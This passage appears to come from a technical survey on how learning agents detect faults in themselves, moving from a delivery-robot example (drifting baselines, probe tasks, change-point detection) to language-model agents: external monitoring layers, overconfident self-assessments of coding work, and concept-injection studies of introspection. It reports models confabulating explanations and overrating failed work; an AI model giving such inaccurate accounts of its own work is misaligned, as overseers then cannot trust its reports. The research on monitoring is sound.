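Two seconds is only 0.4 standard deviations, so the share of trips that raise an alarm rises from 0.27 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, too small a change to notice from day to day. After 1,000 trips, or 25 days, the robot is 20 seconds slower. The original baseline would now flag about 84 per cent of trips, while the rolling one still flags about 0.5 per cent. Domberg and Schildbach's running threshold has the same weakness.

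### Faults that enter the record as normal

A fault that is present from the start contaminates the baseline, whether it is frozen or rolling. Suppose a sticky wheel lengthens one trip in five from 60 to 80 seconds while the robot is recording its baseline. The average rises to 64 seconds, and the standard deviation nearly doubles, to 9.4 seconds, because the record mixes two kinds of trip. This raises the upper limit from 75 seconds to 92, so the robot flags fewer than 1 per cent of the sticky trips instead of the 84 per cent it would flag with a clean baseline.

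Statistics that depend less on extreme values reduce the damage. If the robot uses the median trip time, and the median distance from it to measure spread, the limit falls to 82 seconds and the robot catches about a third of the sticky trips. This stops working if the wheel sticks on most trips, because the median is then the time of a faulty trip. Leaving out trips that raise an alarm does little to help detect the bearing fault, since 99.5 per cent of the slowing trips raise none.

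### The identification problem

Each residual depends on the world (which here includes the robot's own wheels and motor), the policy that chose the actions, and the model that made the prediction. If all three can change, we cannot tell from the residuals alone which one changed.

Suppose the average size of the robot's prediction errors falls from 6 seconds to 4. The model may have improved, for example by learning that lunchtime trips are slower. The policy may have changed, so the robot now avoids the lobby, where trip times are hard to predict. Or half the staff may be on holiday, leaving the corridors quieter.

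The robot can separate these explanations if it has saved its old model and policy. It first runs the old model on the recent trips. If the old model's errors also average 4 seconds, improvement in the model did not cause the fall in errors. The robot then drives some trips with the old policy and predicts them with the old model. If the errors return to 6 seconds, the change of policy explains the fall. If they stay at 4, the world has probably changed. The robot also needs a log of its actions and of which version of each program was running.

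Research on continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps learning from rewards as its environment changes, draws similar distinctions. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates virtual drift, in which the agent's observations change but the best action in each situation does not, from real drift, in which the best action for the same observation changes. Real drift occurs, for example, when a robot that used to earn a reward for touching an object now receives a punishment. An agent's own learning mainly causes virtual drift, because new actions lead to new observations.

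*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes policy updates from its definition of a shift. It compares the situations before and after a change for given policy settings, and counts a shift only if the process that generates the data has changed. This definition is sound for an experimenter, who knows what generated the data, but the delivery robot sees only the data.

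Anomalies are harder to detect when other agents are learning too. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when one agent changes its policy, the observations and rewards of the others can also change. If a second delivery robot learns to use the same corridor as the first at nine o'clock, the first robot's trips at that hour will become slower, and the cause will not appear in its own logs.

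A change can also leave no trace in the data. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls a change dormant when the healthy system and the changed one behave identically under the current policy. No statistical test can detect a dormant change through passive observation, however long it lasts, so the agent has to intervene. For example, a delivery robot's weakened brake stays dormant as long as the robot never brakes hard. If the robot then learns a faster route that requires hard braking, the fault's effects will first appear with the new policy and will be mistaken for a problem with that policy.

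### Müller and colleagues on non-stationarity

An environment is non-stationary if its rules change over time. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that non-stationarity is one of the main problems that anomaly detection for learning agents has to solve. They found that most earlier tests left it out. Experimenters had added random noise to an agent's observations, turned its images upside down, or swapped in images from another environment. A detector can handle these cases one image at a time, so the agent only supplies the images. They single out one exception, a sensor whose noise grows gradually, because the anomaly itself changes over time.

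They also argue that agents cause some of the non-stationarity themselves. In their example, an agent drives over a shelf that somebody has moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, which now faces several conditions it never met in training. They call non-stationarity active when the agent's behaviour influences it and passive otherwise.

Their last argument is that coping with change can conflict with detecting it. Designers often train an agent to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task, so that it performs well in new surroundings. A self-driving car trained this way might ignore signs of a forest fire beside the motorway. An agent that adapts automatically to every new situation has a similar problem, because each situation soon becomes normal to it. Müller and colleagues want agents to act sensibly in a new situation and still report it as new.

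They describe the task formally with a model that Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, had proposed for agents in changing environments. A context, c, determines what the agent can observe and how the world responds to its actions. The context can change in the middle of a task, and the agent has to infer it. Müller and colleagues divide all contexts into a normal set and an anomalous set that do not overlap. The detector needs a score, p, such that

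p(c) > p(c′) for every normal context c and every anomalous context c′

For the delivery robot, a dry floor and a lunchtime crowd might be normal contexts, while a wet floor is anomalous. The score must rank both normal contexts above the wet floor, even though the crowd delays the robot more than the wet floor does.

This makes the goal precise but leaves out much of what makes the robot's first week difficult. Müller and colleagues expect enough normal data to be available, and in a footnote they exclude the case where anomalous contexts have contaminated it. The formula also keeps the division between normal and anomalous fixed, so it can't represent new carpet that should count as anomalous on Monday and as normal a month later. The paper is a five-page proposal for a research programme and contains no experiments.

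### When a detector can learn from normal data alone

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising data that did not come from the same source as the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a program can learn to do this from normal examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as the number of normal examples grows, the program's expected error approaches the lowest that any of its available classifiers could reach. This must hold for every pair of normal and anomalous sources in a stated collection.

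The first negative result concerns overlap, where normal and faulty behaviour can produce the same observation. Suppose normal trips average 60 seconds and faulty trips 75, both with a standard deviation of 5. A 70-second trip could be either. If half of all trips are faulty, the best limit above which to class a trip as faulty is 67.5 seconds, and it misclassifies 6.7 per cent of trips. If only 1 per cent are faulty, the best limit is about 75 seconds. A robot that has recorded only normal trips has no data on how common faults are or how long faulty trips take, so it cannot find the best limit.

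Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable problem must meet. For every share α of anomalous data,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal data + α × lowest error on anomalous data

In the example, the right-hand side is zero because the rule "every trip is normal" makes no errors on normal trips and the rule "every trip is faulty" makes none on faulty trips. But no single rule achieves both, and the left-hand side is 6.7 per cent when α is one half. The condition therefore fails, so learnability fails too.

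Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the task can remain unlearnable for classifiers of limited flexibility that may accept infinitely many observations as normal. For standard fully connected neural networks, the task is learnable across all non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible observations is finite. Their proofs that the task is learnable need further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between normal and anomalous data. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion when performance is measured by AUC, which does not depend on how common anomalies are.

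Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker definition. Fang and colleagues require a number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every source in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also let the number depend on the unknown source, so the program keeps collecting examples until it has enough. Under this definition, a minimum distance between normal and anomalous data is sufficient by itself. If the robot knows that faulty readings always differ from every possible normal reading by more than 10 seconds, it can accept any reading within 10 seconds of a recorded trip and flag the rest. It will never accept a faulty reading, and its false alarms become rarer as the record grows. To calculate in advance how many trips this will take, the robot also needs a limit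 on how widely normal readings can spread. Without a minimum distance or some other restriction, the task can be unlearnable even under the weaker definition.

All these proofs assume that the normal examples are independent and come from one fixed source. A learning robot's trips satisfy neither assumption, so the positive results don't apply to it. One contaminated 90-second trip would make the distance rule accept every trip from 80 to 100 seconds. The negative results are still relevant, because a robot that has stopped changing is a special case of one that may change.

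Fang and colleagues' negative results concern a guarantee for a whole collection of sources, though, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail in a particular corridor. They also concern decisions about single observations, so they do not rule out detecting a lasting change from a sequence of trips. The robot can't classify one 70-second trip with confidence, but the averages of 16 normal trips and 16 faulty ones would be 12 standard deviations apart.

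### Detectors that measure something other than novelty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a different objection, that many detectors measure something other than novelty. These detectors take a classifier trained on familiar categories and examine either its uncertainty or its features, the internal numbers it calculates from an image. High uncertainty shows that the classifier cannot choose between the categories it knows. Unusual features show that the image differs from the training images in ways the classifier has learned to measure.

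Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A detector based on distance between features had an AUC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the classifier's training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Uncertainty was also an unreliable sign that an image was unfamiliar. Familiar images that contained several objects made classifiers uncertain, and detectors separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6. In tests of 14 models, with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, detectors based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

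The delivery robot can make both mistakes. It is uncertain about its arrival time in a crowded corridor, although it has encountered hundreds of crowds. When it first crosses a wet floor, it confidently predicts that it will arrive in 60 seconds.

Li and colleagues trained part of a classifier on growing amounts of familiar data and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. This result matters most for an agent that is still learning. Some detectors rely on the uncertainty that a model has because its data are limited. Disagreement between several models estimates the same uncertainty. It disappears as the data grow, even though the agent can still meet new kinds of input. A robot that relies on it could therefore get worse at noticing novelty as it gains experience.

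They tested several fixes. Combining features with uncertainty helped on some data sets but not others. Adding a category for "anything else" worked only when the new objects resembled the examples in that category. Training a model to be uncertain about unusual images improved most detection results but cut its accuracy by over 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images. A larger model trained on far more data did better, but its features still did not fully separate familiar images from similar unfamiliar ones.

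These experiments used image and text classifiers. They don't show that comparing a world model's prediction with the outcome will fail, because the outcome supplies information that a classifier never receives. The warning still partly applies, since the residual measures only the prediction's error, which can be large in a familiar situation and small in a new one. Li and colleagues also don't claim that detection is impossible. A dog is clearly different from a truck, but training a model only to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn the features that distinguish a truck from a dog.

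### Two baselines at different speeds

The simplest way to detect the worn bearing is to add a second rolling baseline that changes more slowly. Suppose the first baseline gives each new trip a weight of 0.01 and the second gives it a weight of 0.001. On a healthy robot, the difference between the two baselines has a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, so the robot can raise an alarm when they differ by 0.9 seconds. If each trip takes 0.02 seconds longer than the last, the baselines differ by that much after about 125 trips, or three days, when trips are only 2.5 seconds longer than they were at the start.

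Comparing the baselines is much more sensitive than testing single trips, but the baselines also separate when the robot learns an improvement. The sign of the difference only helps a little in telling an improvement from a fault, because the robot could be faster after learning a shortcut or after a fault that makes it skip a safety stop. The slower baseline also adapts to the fault eventually. Once the bearing stops getting worse, the remaining gap halves every 693 trips, or about 17 days. Keeping a frozen copy of the original baseline avoids this and takes almost no memory.

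### Saved versions of the policy

An agent can rerun a saved policy to find a fault that learning has hidden. Suppose a robot learns a new route that saves 15 seconds per trip, while a slipping wheel adds 8. The average trip falls from 60 to 53 seconds, which looks like a success. If the robot then drives ten trips with its old policy, their average should be 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.6 seconds for that average. Instead it is about 68 seconds, which is five standard deviations too slow. The test requires the robot to make ten trips that are slower than those on its new route.

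Some continual-learning agents already keep old versions, although for another purpose. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) describes an agent that learns specialised world models and policies for different situations. By contrast, after an alarm, Domberg and Schildbach's program trains only on data collected since the change, because a car that kept learning from data about its old grip might take corners too fast for longer. The robot can do both if it keeps its old versions for testing and leaves them out of training.

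An old policy is a fair test only where it still works. The comparison fails if, for example, the new carpet has made the old route impassable. Running the old policy may also be dangerous, so the robot should first check that the policy respects current safety limits.

### Fixed probe tasks

A probe task is a test that the robot repeats in the same way even as its policy changes. For example, each morning it could drive 10 metres at a fixed motor setting and time itself between two wall markers. Since the actions are the same each time, a slower time cannot be due to learning.

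*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) applies this principle by adding a separate detector to an existing learning program. At regular intervals, the agent runs a probing episode in which it chooses its actions at random. Only the detector receives the results. It keeps a history of rewards and of next situations for each combination of situation, action and step, and tests each history for a change in its average. If any test raises an alarm, the method restarts the learner and the histories.

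This addresses the identification problem because, as long as the recorded situation includes everything relevant, the result of a given action in that situation depends only on the world, not on the policy that chose the action. The probes are still necessary because a good learner gradually stops trying actions that seem inferior, so it never finds out whether the result of one of them has changed.

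Gerogiannis and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed the alternatives on their benchmarks, including some where the environment changed gradually. They also calculate that the leading earlier method of this type, which detects changes indirectly by testing whether the learner performs worse than a theoretical limit, would need at least 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> episodes before it could raise an alarm. A mathematical guarantee of good long-run performance therefore doesn't show that a robot will detect a fault within a practical amount of time.

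The guarantee assumes that the world stays constant between abrupt changes, the changes are far enough apart, and the agent can reach the situations that change. The number of histories grows quickly. With 20 situations, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 800 histories for rewards and 16,000 for what happens next. Random actions are unsuitable for a robot among people. A fixed manoeuvre is safer, but a test that only drives straight will not find a fault that affects only turns.

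The less often the robot probes, the longer it takes to detect a shift. The cumulative sum needed about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which takes about 50 trips if one trip in five is a probe and about 200 if one in 20 is. The robot delivers parcels less efficiently on probe trips, so probing more often to detect shifts sooner reduces its daily performance.

### Predicting learning progress

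Instead of expecting constant errors, the robot can predict how its errors should change as it learns. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes an agent with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the second predicts how large the error of the first network's previous version would have been. The agent then calculates

progress = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

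where the error is the mean squared error. If the previous version's squared error was typically 36 and the current one's is 30, progress is ln(36/30) = 0.18. For pure noise, such as the random television, it averages zero. The method uses progress as a reward, to direct exploration towards things the agent can learn. The delivery robot could also use it as an alarm. If the squared error rises to 81, progress is −0.81, and something has made the current model worse than its predecessor.

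However, the signal is slow. *Subjective functions* (2025) says the main challenge for methods of this kind is that errors in sensor predictions are noisy. Suppose the robot's absolute errors have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and an update should reduce their average by half a second. The robot needs about 500 trips with each version before that reduction is twice its standard error. A fault that only slows learning would be even harder to detect. Negative progress is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the policy has taken the robot into an unfamiliar part of the building.

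To decide when adaptation has finished, Domberg and Schildbach's program checks whether the prediction residuals, the reward and several internal measures of learning have settled, because a single measure can settle too early. For instance, the policy trains inside the world model and may appear to have finished learning before the model represents the harder situations. In one failed run with the four-legged robot, the measures never settled and the program eventually ended the attempt, which is evidence that an agent can recognise an unsuccessful adaptation.

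Settled measures do not show that the robot is healthy, though. After the model car adapted to the real track, its observation residual was still higher than in simulation. After it adapted to the socks, it drove more slowly and earned less reward. In both cases the program needs a new baseline, which will include the poorer performance.

### Change-point detection

Change-point methods try to detect when the source of the data changed. Many assume that the environment is piecewise stationary, meaning that it stays constant between abrupt changes. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes this assumption explicitly, as do Gerogiannis and colleagues. The assumption suits abrupt changes, such as new carpet laid over a weekend, but not the gradual change in an agent's behaviour as it learns.

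Suppose the robot gets faster by 0.02 seconds per trip and monitors itself with the cumulative sum from earlier, which compares every trip with 60 seconds. After 125 trips, the average is half a standard deviation below 60, which equals the allowance. The total for fast trips then starts to climb and usually raises a false alarm by about trip 175. The robot can avoid this by subtracting the improvement it expects from the 60 seconds. But if it expects 0.02 seconds per trip and actually improves by 0.03, the difference reaches 2.5 seconds after 250 trips, and the total starts to climb towards a false alarm again.

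It therefore matters which quantity the robot tests. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides environmental changes into changes in the inputs, in how the world responds to actions, and in the rewards. Inputs are the worst choice for a learning robot, because every new policy alters them. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) mentions a more promising test, which checks whether the optimal Q-values have changed. These are the rewards the best possible policy would earn, so they depend on the environment, not on the robot's current policy. The robot still has to estimate them from the actions it has tried, and a change of policy can make those estimates more accurate in some situations and less accurate in others.

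### Protected training

Contamination is easiest to prevent at the start. Kennedy's protected training phase keeps attacks away while the monitors learn, and an engineer could inspect the delivery robot's wheels and sensors before its first recorded trip. The inspection would have found the sticky wheel, but it would miss any fault the engineer didn't know to look for.

Protection also has to last long enough to estimate normal variation accurately. After one day and 40 trips, the estimated standard deviation is typically wrong by about 11 per cent. If it is 11 per cent too low, a limit set at three estimated standard deviations is really at 2.66 true standard deviations, and false alarms are almost three times as common as planned.

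The larger problem is that a protected record describes only the policy the robot had at the time. Müller and colleagues discuss two ways to handle this. The designer can train the detector together with the agent, but the detector then has to allow for the agent's learning. Or the designer can wait until the agent has finished learning, then record extra runs with the final policy. The second option gives a stable baseline but requires more runs. It also leaves the robot without a finished detector while it is learning, when it probably makes most of its mistakes. The robot has to repeat the extra runs whenever it starts learning again.

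### Pausing learning after an alarm

Müller and colleagues suggest that an agent could use an anomaly score to decide whether to keep adapting. If the delivery robot stops updating its policy and model after an alarm, any change during the pause must come from the world or from chance. The pause also stops the robot from learning to predict a broken sensor's false readings.

Pauses take little time from learning if alarms are rare. At a false alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, pausing for 20 trips after each false alarm takes up about 5 per cent of the robot's learning time. With the frozen baseline and the 45-second shortcut, half of all trips would raise an alarm, so the robot would hardly learn at all.

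When the alarm goes off, the robot has usually already learned from some faulty data. The cumulative sum gives a rough estimate of how much, because the change probably began soon after the total was last at zero. In the carpet example, that was ten trips before the alarm. If a sensor has failed, the robot should discard those ten trips and restore the model it saved before them. If the carpet is new, they are the most useful trips it has, and the older ones are out of date. Until the robot knows the cause, it should store the ten trips separately from the older ones and learn from neither group.

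How long a pause should last also depends on whether help is available. Domberg and Schildbach compare an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. If the inspection robot damages a joint, it only needs to adapt enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could worsen the damage. The rover has no mechanic, so it has to keep learning with the damaged joint and accept the extra strain.

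## Self-monitoring in language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. A language-model agent runs one in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. If such a model replaced the delivery robot's planner, it could in principle try every task described so far on itself, because its input can include its log, its earlier reasoning and a description of what went wrong.

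How well it can do these tasks depends on the evidence it uses:

| Evidence | Example | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Action record | Called the lift four times, no reply | The software around the model |
| Stated confidence | 90 per cent sure that the parcel belongs in room 12 | The model |
| Report about internal states | Nothing unusual affected the planning | The model |

The software writes the action record as events happen, so the record stays accurate even when the model is confused. The model's stated confidence and its reports about its internal states come from the same network whose work is in doubt, and that network is good enough at producing text to make either sound convincing whether or not it is true. Before relying on them, someone has to compare the stated confidence with results, and the reports with a change that an experimenter made inside the network.

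### Noticing errors during long tasks

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web or edited documents and spreadsheets. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed an airport code there. It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it had reopened the airline's site.

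Two language models marked possible errors in the runs, and three researchers checked every mark, which gave a total of 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 per cent, without outside help. In 553 of the recoveries, the agent showed that it had noticed the error by mentioning it or taking a step to correct it. The other 172 errors went away as the agent carried on, so recovery doesn't prove that the agent detected the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages and eventually choose the right product without ever mentioning the repetition.

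The agents recovered from 55 per cent of errors in desktop tasks but only 33 per cent in web tasks. Some of that gap may exist because the web recordings had no screenshots, which made recoveries harder to confirm. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Small models do much worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19 per cent of its erroneous steps, and it fixed every error in only 14 per cent of the runs that contained any. The tasks were different and another language model judged the results, so the 19 per cent isn't directly comparable with Duan and colleagues' 52 per cent.

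In all these tasks the surroundings respond to the agent. A web page that doesn't change after a click gives the agent a residual, just as a late trip gives the robot one. Correction is harder when the model has only its own reasoning to go on. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, such self-correction does not reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. In one comparison described in the survey, GPT-3.5 answered 66 per cent of questions correctly and corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors. The strongest model answered 94 per cent correctly but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its errors, perhaps because those that remained were the hard ones. How often models detected their errors did not predict how often they corrected them. Similarly, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, discussed earlier, recognised hidden changes about equally often but differed greatly in diagnosing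 them.

### A separate monitoring layer

A designer can add a second program that reads the action record, rather than relying on the model to notice problems. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) does this for a low-code agent, which people with little programming experience can assemble from ready-made parts. The second program uses fixed rules to step in if the agent makes the same call with the same inputs more than about three times, if a step takes unusually long, or if the task looks too complex or risky. It then hands the task to a person, with the history so far and an explanation of why the agent stopped.

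| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 517 |
| Successful | 75.78% | 83.56% |
| Average time per run | 10 microseconds | 123 microseconds |
| Handed to a person | 0 | 3 |

Xu presents this as using more computation to get more successes, since monitored runs took about 12 times as long. The difference in success is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor handed over only three tasks, one of which succeeded, while the monitored agent had 44 more successes than the unmonitored one. Handovers therefore can't explain the improvement, and Xu doesn't identify another cause.

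The times are also far too short for a call to a language model, which suggests that the prototype simulated its agent. If so, the factor of 12 is weak evidence about a real one. An extra tenth of a millisecond is negligible in a task lasting several minutes, but a monitor that calls a second language model at every step might double the task's cost. Xu tested only one type of failure and acknowledges this as the main limitation.

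Rules of this kind help when the robot keeps calling a lift that doesn't respond, but not when it promptly delivers the parcel to the wrong room.

### Confidence in finished work

To catch the wrong room, the agent has to judge whether its work is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks, each of which required changes to several files. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the probability that it had succeeded. The AUC columns show how well the estimates separated successes from failures:

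| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUC before the work | AUC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Their judgments were slightly better before the work, when they had only the task description and the existing code, than after it, when they could read the solution. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence and distracts it from how hard the task was.

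Overconfidence alone is easy to fix with a record of past results. Kaddour and colleagues cut GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1 by rescaling its estimates to match its results. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so they would still be a poor guide to which solutions a person should inspect.

Estimates made during the work were not much more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters. But it fell by 46 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and only 38 on tasks that failed, so a large fall did not indicate that a task would fail.

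Kaddour and colleagues improved the estimates somewhat by telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs first. In one task, the ordinary reviewer read a small, sensible-looking change and gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would drop the new information and gave the change, which did fail, 25 per cent. Over all the models, the share of failed tasks that reviewers rated at 70 per cent or more fell from 72 per cent to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work about equally, so rescaling the estimates could have had the same effect.

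A confidence score can also fail when it relies on the same checks used to filter the answers. The analytics agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) first calculated its confidence from its own checks, but it returned only answers that had passed them, so most got the same score. Its developers replaced the score with a statistical model that includes the length and complexity of the database query, since the agent tended to fail on complicated queries.

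Another option is to measure a model's activations, the numbers a network calculates while it processes text, instead of its output. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained programs to predict an agent's success from its activations. These programs predicted success better than measures based on the agent's output in three kinds of interactive programming task. The models were small, with at most 14 billion adjustable values, and the method requires access to the activations, which companies usually don't give their customers.

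### When to call a costlier model

If a cheap model's confidence is informative, an agent can accept its confident answers and send the rest to a more expensive model, as the delivery robot did with its quick and slow models. The average cost per answer is

cheap model's fee + share sent on × expensive model's fee

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap model, JEV, made 4,850 judgments of other models' answers and referred the 23 per cent in which its confidence was below 0.9 to GPT-6. The combination was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent for GPT-6 alone, and cost 33 per cent as much. It could match GPT-6 because the two models made mistakes on different items.

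These figures imply that JEV's own fee is about a tenth of GPT-6's. If a cheap model with the same fee had to pass 80 per cent of its items on to GPT-6, the total would be about 90 per cent of GPT-6's fee, so the arrangement would hardly be worth building. Passing on 80 per cent is realistic for a weak first model. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Kev-4B had to pass on that share of items in one benchmark to come within a point of Claude Opus. A newer version of JEV came equally close after passing on 10 per cent. On a harder benchmark, even that version passed on 60 per cent and still finished two points behind.

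Poor calibration can also reduce quality. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) applies the method to marking students' work. Using a small and a large Claude model cut costs by 76 per cent compared with always using the large one. With two Gemini models, agreement with human markers fell measurably because the small model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes.

Confidence may not be what makes these systems work. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that earlier studies had not compared confidence with the information already available in the question's wording. If long questions are usually the hard ones, a rule that escalates every long question might work as well without requiring any self-knowledge. The successful examples also concern single judgments. For long programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58 suggest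 that escalating low-confidence solutions would be little better than escalating solutions at random.

### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

A model's reports about its internal states are harder to check than its confidence, because usually nobody knows what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this by causing the internal state himself. Anthropic, the AI company where he did the work, first published it in October 2025.

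Lindsey used a method called concept injection. He asked a model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the concept of bread. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed the question and answered, he added the vector to its activations at one layer.

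A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected an injected thought, named the right concept, and gave a coherent answer. The model also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models falsely reported one. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The models didn't start saying "yes", so the injections were not simply making them agree with anything.

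A detection rate of 20 per cent is low for a monitor, even though the model was told what to look for, a hint that an agent at work would not get. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injection trials appeared successful. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so false alarms could outnumber real detections if internal faults were rare.

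In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model can tell its own output from someone else's. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the bread vector into the model's earlier activations, the model said it had intended the word and gave a reason for it. This suggests that the model checks its output against its earlier activations, much as an animal compares a sensation with a copy of its own motor command. The experiment also shows that changing those activations can make the check give the wrong result.

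### Replications and criticisms

Several groups have repeated the experiment with open models, whose activations anyone can examine. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports injecting 821 concepts into two very large models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither gave a false alarm, although there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection.

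Naming the concept was much harder, and even at the best layers the models were right in only about 13 or 14 per cent of answers. Three out of four of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple". Its wrong guesses weren't related to the injected concept, though they should have been if it had partly recognised that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was.

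Injection can also make a model agree to strange claims. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. At some layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At other layers, correct reports about itself were clearly more common, so the effect survives these controls, but only at some settings.

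*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces where the ability to detect injections comes from. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42 per cent of trials without one and about 40 per cent of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. After that training, the false alarms disappeared. In a second model with published intermediate versions, the improvement came when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

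In the trained network, one group of components responds to the injection and suppresses a second group, which otherwise produces the answer "no". When Macar and colleagues weakened the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. This resembles lowering an alarm threshold, although detection rose far more than false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signs that open models can detect an injection that stopped before they were asked about it.

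*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that these results might show only a general sensitivity to anything odd. In Lindsey's trials, something was unusual exactly when the activations had been changed, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something was unusual. The paper adds trials in which the activations were left alone but the text told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When asked to choose between a change to the text, a change to the activations and no change, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of change apart.

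Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel claim only that these tests don't establish introspection, not that models lack it. Even a general sensitivity would be useful for self-monitoring, since an alarm doesn't have to identify its cause. But an agent that can't tell a manipulated instruction from a fault in its own processing can't determine which to repair.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight smaller models could not reliably report whether a change to them was real or a sham. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, their reports distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. In two models he examined more closely, however, a simple statistical program detected the change from the activations with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy. When he trained a model to report such changes, it classified 100 changed and 100 unchanged trials without a mistake. The information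 was therefore present in the network but didn't reach the model's answers without special training. A designer who can read the activations would do better to monitor them directly than to ask the model.

### Descriptions of learned behaviour

A self-model also needs to predict behaviour. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises a finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained to behave in a certain way, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, can describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it.

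Results are much weaker for behaviour that nobody deliberately trained. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured twelve models or versions of models in nine tests, including how often each gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations and calculated the correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship:

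| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Your own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Your own behaviour, with your past results | 0.19 |
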